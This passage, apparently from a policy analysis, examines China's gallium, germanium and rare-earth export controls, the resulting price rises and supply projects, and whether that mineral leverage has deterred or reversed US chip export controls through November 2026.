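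China has also tried to close these routes. In May 2025 more than ten ministries, including the Ministry of State Security, began a joint campaign against smuggling and transshipment. A foreign refiner caught supplying American customers could lose its only practical source of raw gallium, and the US market may be too small to justify that risk. Kumar and Kotasthane argue that smuggling and rerouting weaken any ban on a single country, but they do not estimate how much metal moved this way. Other disputes can also disrupt the routes. Japan provided 22 per cent of US gallium metal imports in 2021–2024, but China interrupted Japan's own gallium supply in 2026.

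### Prices and shortages

Gallium prices in Rotterdam rose more than 43 per cent within a month of the 2023 announcement. By May 2025 they were $687 a kilogram, more than 150 per cent above the pre-control price, while prices inside China had fallen. Kumar and Kotasthane put international germanium prices in January 2026 at 2.2 to 2.5 times their January 2023 level. European prices suggest a steeper rise, since germanium metal had already reached $5,380 a kilogram in October 2025, almost four times the 2023 average. By September 2026 both metals cost nine to ten times as much outside China as when the controls began, according to Reuters figures in Guancha's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026).

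Prices kept climbing after China suspended the ban because licensing still restricted sales to every country and demand was growing for AI, fibre networks and infrared imaging. They rose far more than the USGS had predicted even for a complete halt in exports. Its model covered a single year and started from the stocks available before the controls, which buyers then ran down. According to the 2025 edition of Schnebele's summary, those stocks were difficult to rebuild because MOFCOM required every export to have a committed end user.

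The direct cost to the United States is still small. The country spent about $66 million on imported germanium metal and dioxide in 2025. At ten times the 2023 price, the same quantities would cost around $300 million, less than a tenth of the USGS estimate of the cost of a full cutoff of gallium and germanium.

A few military suppliers could easily face a shortage that doesn't show up in national totals. CSIS counts more than 11,000 US Defense Department parts that require gallium, and Schnebele reports that many defence applications have no effective substitute for gallium arsenide or gallium nitride. Chalcogenide glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses, but a senior executive at the American manufacturer Edmund Optics told Reuters that no material is a one-for-one substitute and that switching means redesigning the product.

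Documented stoppages are much rarer than warnings about them. South Korean sources told CSIS that companies there had waited months for licences and that MOFCOM had refused some. CSIS names no American factory that stopped for lack of gallium, and says the full effect on production lines is unclear. The only company it cites as declaring itself unable to meet deliveries is Henkel, a German adhesives maker that was short of antimony. Kumar and Kotasthane's conclusion that the controls failed is therefore reasonable for reported gallium consumption, but premature for germanium and for military suppliers, whose stocks and orders are mostly secret.

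### Plants running and plants announced

Kumar and Kotasthane expect high prices to weaken China's position in the long run, because other countries know how to produce both metals and left the business mainly over cost. CSIS is less confident, because China could flood the market as soon as a competitor opened. Chinese producers also have better technology. One company, Sunresin, makes up to 90 per cent of the specialised resin used in the cheapest method of extracting gallium from refinery liquid. China restricted this extraction technology in 2025, and industry sources told CSIS that resin exports then stopped.

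The plants now operating in North America mostly recycle or refine material from elsewhere. A company in New York purifies imported gallium and factory scrap, and Neo Performance Materials recycles gallium scrap in Canada. Companies in Utah and Oklahoma use imported and recycled germanium to make wafers for satellite solar cells and a chemical for optical fibre. A mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate containing germanium, some of which goes to Canada for refining. Tonnages for these operations are not public, and Tolcin could not reliably estimate US germanium recycling.

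A Tennessee mine that produced germanium-bearing concentrate has been idle since November 2023. The concentrate went to Nyrstar's smelter in Clarksville, where the company had proposed a $150 million plant to recover gallium and germanium. Nyrstar believed the plant could meet up to 80 per cent of US demand for the two metals, but CSIS reports that financing and engineering problems stalled the project.

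Most of the potential new gallium would come from alumina refineries. CSIS listed these plans in 2025:

| Project | Planned gallium output a year | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlodar, Kazakhstan | 15 tons | Second half of 2026 |
| Metlen, Greece | 50 tons | By 2027 |
| Stade, Germany (restart) | 40 tons | By 2027 |
| Rio Tinto, Quebec | 40 tons | None given |
| South32 and Alcoa refineries, Western Australia | Up to 40 tons | None given |

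Together they would produce about 185 tons, more than China's net gallium exports in 2022. The US government is backing the project at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. In April 2026 the United States and Australia promised more than $3.5 billion for critical mineral projects, including some for gallium and germanium. In November 2025 the US government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

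Guancha also reports that S&P Global expects eight announced projects to raise gallium supply outside China from about 5 tons to 386 tons by 2030 if all go to plan. Because demand is growing about 12 per cent a year, buyers outside China would still need to get around 65 per cent of their gallium from China. For germanium, projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States could raise refining capacity outside China to 126 tons, about 48 per cent of expected demand there.

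S&P expected supply outside China at the end of 2026 to fall short of demand by 678 tons of gallium and 177 tons of germanium. Buyers would need to fill these gaps from China or from stocks, so factories would not necessarily go without that amount. The gallium figure is more than four times China's net exports in 2022, so S&P probably defines demand more broadly than the USGS does.

Companies are more likely to build these plants if they are confident that prices will stay high. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* finds that G7 countries could recover large amounts relative to demand, but production needs government support. Low prices helped close Australia's Pinjarra gallium refinery in the 1990s. MTM Critical Metals, which planned to start extracting gallium from scrap in Texas in early 2026, was negotiating a guaranteed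 minimum price with its American buyer in case prices collapsed.

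## Can mineral controls deter or reverse US chip controls?

China's mineral controls have not led the United States to abandon the chip controls it introduced in October 2022, or stopped it from tightening them in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The rare-earth controls of 2025 did help China get one new American rule suspended, and they probably helped restore sales of some chips and chip-design software. No comparable concession followed the gallium and germanium controls.

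Deterring a new US chip rule, reversing an existing one and raising the economic cost of keeping one are different outcomes. Higher costs are visible in prices and idle factories, and the US government publishes most reversals. Deterrence is the hardest to detect because officials rarely announce rules they decided against.

### The exchange since 2022

*Security Holism* (Combs, 2025) lists each side's moves up to April 2025. It is testimony to a US congressional commission by the head of supply chain research at the consultancy Trivium China. The table here covers the main exchanges and continues to November 2026.

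| US measure | China's response | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which Japan and the Netherlands partly matched in 2023 | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Widened the controls in October 2023 |
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | Widened them again in December 2024 |
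| 2 December 2024: controls on 24 more types of chipmaking tool | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | Issued a worldwide AI-chip rule in January 2025, but dropped it in May |
| 2 April 2025: worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that month, then allowed them in July |
| 30 September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: licences for foreign-made magnets with Chinese content | Threatened a 100 per cent tariff, then suspended its rule in November |
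| 16 November 2026: new rules on rented computing power and on chip exports to five countries | Threatened countermeasures, but extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban | Put the rules into effect on 19 November |

The first three exchanges show no deterrence. Washington widened its controls three and a half months after China began licensing gallium and germanium, and again 14 months later. The new administration did drop the January 2025 rule that would have required licences for AI chips in most countries, but its stated reasons were that the rule burdened American companies and strained relations with friendly governments. China's measures mainly raised the price of the two metals.

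Combs doubts that reversal was the main aim. In Combs's account, China matches each foreign measure in both symbolism and effect, partly to warn against going further, so it answered controls on chips with controls on metals used in chips. The official purpose of the December 2024 ban was to keep dual-use goods from military users, but when MOFCOM defended the ban, it complained that Washington had "abused export control measures", which comes close to admitting retaliation.

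Combs also argues that China's responses have become faster as officials prepared measures in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) treats China's one-day response in December 2024 as a departure from its earlier practice. But the change looks smaller in Combs's timeline, where graphite licensing came three days after the October 2023 chip rules. Gallium licensing came three days after the Netherlands restricted exports of its chipmaking equipment, though nine months after the first American controls.

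### Rare earths, design software and Nvidia's chips

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It was responding to President Trump's tariffs, not to a chip rule. China matched the tariffs, but equal tariffs did it more harm because it sells more to the United States than it buys. Combs thinks China used rare earths to offset that disadvantage.

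The effects reached factories outside China within about two months. Evenett, citing *Financial Times* reports, writes that some manufacturers held only about a week's stock of magnets, that Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and that Indian carmakers cut output. The gallium and germanium controls had led to many similar warnings but hardly any documented stoppages.

The new licences did not deter Washington from adding a chip control. Within days it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a processor designed to comply with the earlier limits. In late May the Commerce Department also required the main suppliers of chip-design software to get licences for sales to China. It withdrew that requirement in early July, after talks in London at which China agreed to speed up rare-earth approvals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in June that Washington would remove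 its countermeasures once China delivered rare earths, which links the software decision fairly directly to minerals.

In the same month, the US government told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales, which it had halted three months earlier, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Lutnick said publicly that this was part of the deal over magnets. There were other reasons too. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and Lutnick argued that selling a weaker American chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

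Both decisions reversed controls, but those controls were only weeks or months old. Washington had imposed the software requirement during the dispute over rare-earth licences, so it could trade the requirement away without loosening any control that predated April.

The Trump administration's decision on the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, went further. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China if the US government received a 25 per cent cut. This loosened a long-standing policy, since earlier controls had blocked such chips. The decision also has the weakest link to minerals. In his announcement, Trump cited American jobs and taxpayers and mentioned no concession on rare earths. The trade truce with China was then less than six weeks old, and the decision may have been partly meant to preserve it.

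### The Busan truce

The most direct exchange of mineral controls for technology controls came in the autumn of 2025. The US Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. On 30 September the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The rule would have added thousands of Chinese companies, in chips and many other industries.

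Nine days later, MOFCOM announced its broadest mineral controls so far. From 1 December, foreign companies would have needed Chinese approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, or if the producer had used Chinese extraction, refining or magnet-making technology. MOFCOM would have refused most licences for military users and considered semiconductor cases one by one. The US chip controls reach foreign-made goods in a similar way. According to one assessment that Evenett cites, China's rule could have required its approval even for an American processor made in an American plant and sent to an American laboratory. The regime was so elaborate that officials had probably begun drafting it before the Affiliates Rule appeared.

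Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised general licences, which allow an established customer to buy up to a set volume for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, about six weeks after publishing it. China's April 2025 licensing requirement and the US chip controls of 2022 to 2024 remained in place.

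The two governments have since renewed these concessions together. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington extended its own to the same date, effective the same day (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that during a call three days earlier, both sides had agreed to strengthen cooperation.

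The Affiliates Rule is therefore the clearest case of reversal, though a temporary one. Mineral pressure was one of several reasons for it. An earlier tariff truce was about to expire, which would have returned tariffs to more than 100 per cent, and the Busan agreement also covered fentanyl, port fees, farm purchases and the ownership of TikTok. Still, car plants had already stopped for lack of magnets that year, so Washington had good reason to take the October threat seriously.

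### Supplies to the United States after the truce

Supplies to American buyers did not return to normal. Evenett compared Chinese exports before and after the truce and found that the United States was the only major destination where shipments of every rare-earth metal were below average.

| Chinese exports to the United States | November 2025–April 2026 | Four-year average = 100 | Lowest of the four earlier periods |
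|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 3.06 million kg | 91 | 3.20 million kg |
| Mixed or alloyed rare earths | 67,000 kg | 40 | 89,150 kg |
| Other rare-earth metals | 45 kg | 0.7 | 235 kg |
| Yttrium metal | None | 0 | 1,000 kg |

Meanwhile, China's magnet exports were 25 per cent above average to the world as a whole and 36 per cent above average to the European Union. Evenett suggests that the American shortfall may be "delayed punishment" for the 2025 trade war.

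That is possible, but customs figures cannot establish it because they don't show how much American companies tried to buy or how many licences MOFCOM refused. China also shipped no neodymium, dysprosium, terbium or cerium metal to the United States, but shipments of each had already fallen to zero in at least one earlier period. The yttrium figure covers metal but not oxide. Magnets are the better test because trade in them is steadier, and the magnet shortfall was only 9 per cent.

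Supplies apparently remained restricted later in the year. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". By holding some supplies back, Beijing can offer or withhold them if Washington takes a harder line.

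### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The controls had long covered shipments of chips but not remote use, so Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers also now need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington fears that chips are being diverted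 from these countries to China.

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry named a mineral in its statement. A week later, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban.

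This does not fit easily with a strict pattern of matched retaliation, though Combs was writing six months before the truce. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. China has also used other tools during the truce. In August it responded to American restrictions with tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six American entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

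The threat of renewed mineral controls failed to deter the November rule. It may still be deterring others, since Washington has kept the broader Affiliates Rule suspended. The scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign that month had also made inaction politically riskier at home, and American officials were trying to close loopholes.

### Which side can replace its supplies faster?

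People who think mineral leverage can make chip controls too damaging for the United States to maintain can point to the concessions of 2025. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Reuters that China had secured an "easing of the technology embargo" while the United States had gained nothing strategically. Wang was describing a year of diplomacy, not the effect of minerals alone. Evenett credits minerals more directly, arguing that China can cut supplies again at short notice because it suspended its October regime without abolishing it, and that generous shipments now leave it with more to withhold later.

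The Carnegie Endowment paper calls China's advantage "potent—but potentially eroding". Each restriction gives other governments and companies a reason to pay more for supplies from elsewhere. The paper recommends that Washington speed up mining at home and in allied countries while enforcing its chip controls more tightly. It cites the gallium and germanium licences as an example of limited harm, because buyers responded by stockpiling and sellers by rerouting shipments. That judgement dates from February 2025, before most of the price rise and two months before China's rare-earth controls. The paper did identify rare-earth magnets, which those controls covered, as the most serious danger.

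How long leverage takes to erode matters more than whether it erodes. Combs sees no quick or cheap way for the United States to produce most minerals at home. The Carnegie paper estimates that over 90 per cent of China's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and export controls prevent China from buying the most advanced lithography machines. It is likely to take years for the United States to replace Chinese minerals and for China to replace Taiwanese chips.

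A magnet cutoff would take effect faster than chip controls, though. A car plant needs new magnets for every vehicle and may stop when a week's stock runs out. A data centre that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it has, so chip controls slow the growth of China's computing power. This difference gives China the advantage in a short confrontation, even if the chip controls do more lasting damage.

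Leaks weaken both sides' controls. Chinese gallium probably reached American buyers through third countries during the ban. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Better enforcement would therefore strengthen the American position without new kinds of controls.

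Those who want to preserve the US lead in AI computing power tend to favour tighter chip controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. If the gallium ban is typical, the United States can keep its controls and accept higher prices. But if the magnet shortage of 2025 is typical, tighter controls could shut factories before new suppliers are ready, and Washington might end up selling chips to get magnets. The magnet shortage is the better guide to the next few years, because China has already shown that it will restrict magnets and there are few substitutes for its supply.

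### Why 2010 is a poor guide

The 2010 halt can be cited as evidence that withholding rare earths works, because Japan released the trawler captain within days, or that it doesn't, because Japan then found other suppliers and kept the islands. The Carnegie paper describes the halt both as a signal of what China could do and as a weapon that was "not immediately effective". Combs's timeline begins in 2018 and leaves it out.

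The 2010 halt to Japan is a weak comparison for the dispute over chip controls, partly because China denied restricting exports and so could not openly offer to lift the restrictions. Its 2025 controls were published rules with starting dates, and negotiators could suspend them in exchange for the US suspending one of its own rules. Open controls are easier to bargain with, although they reveal China's intentions and encourage buyers to look for other suppliers.

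Japan could also meet China's immediate demand with a single act, sending the detained Chinese captain home. US chip controls are a continuing policy that officials revise as technology changes and companies find ways around them. To reverse them for good, China would have to keep up the threat for years, which would give other countries time to build mines and refineries. The truce's short extensions reflect this problem. The two governments have not settled the dispute, and each can bring back its suspended rule in January.

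The 2010 restrictions covered unprocessed rare earths, so Japanese manufacturers could still buy magnets and other processed goods from China. China's gallium controls likewise restricted a raw metal, which companies in other countries could refine, recycle and resell. The 2025 rare-earth restrictions also covered finished magnets. China makes these as well as most of the metals in them, so foreign buyers have fewer ways around a cutoff.
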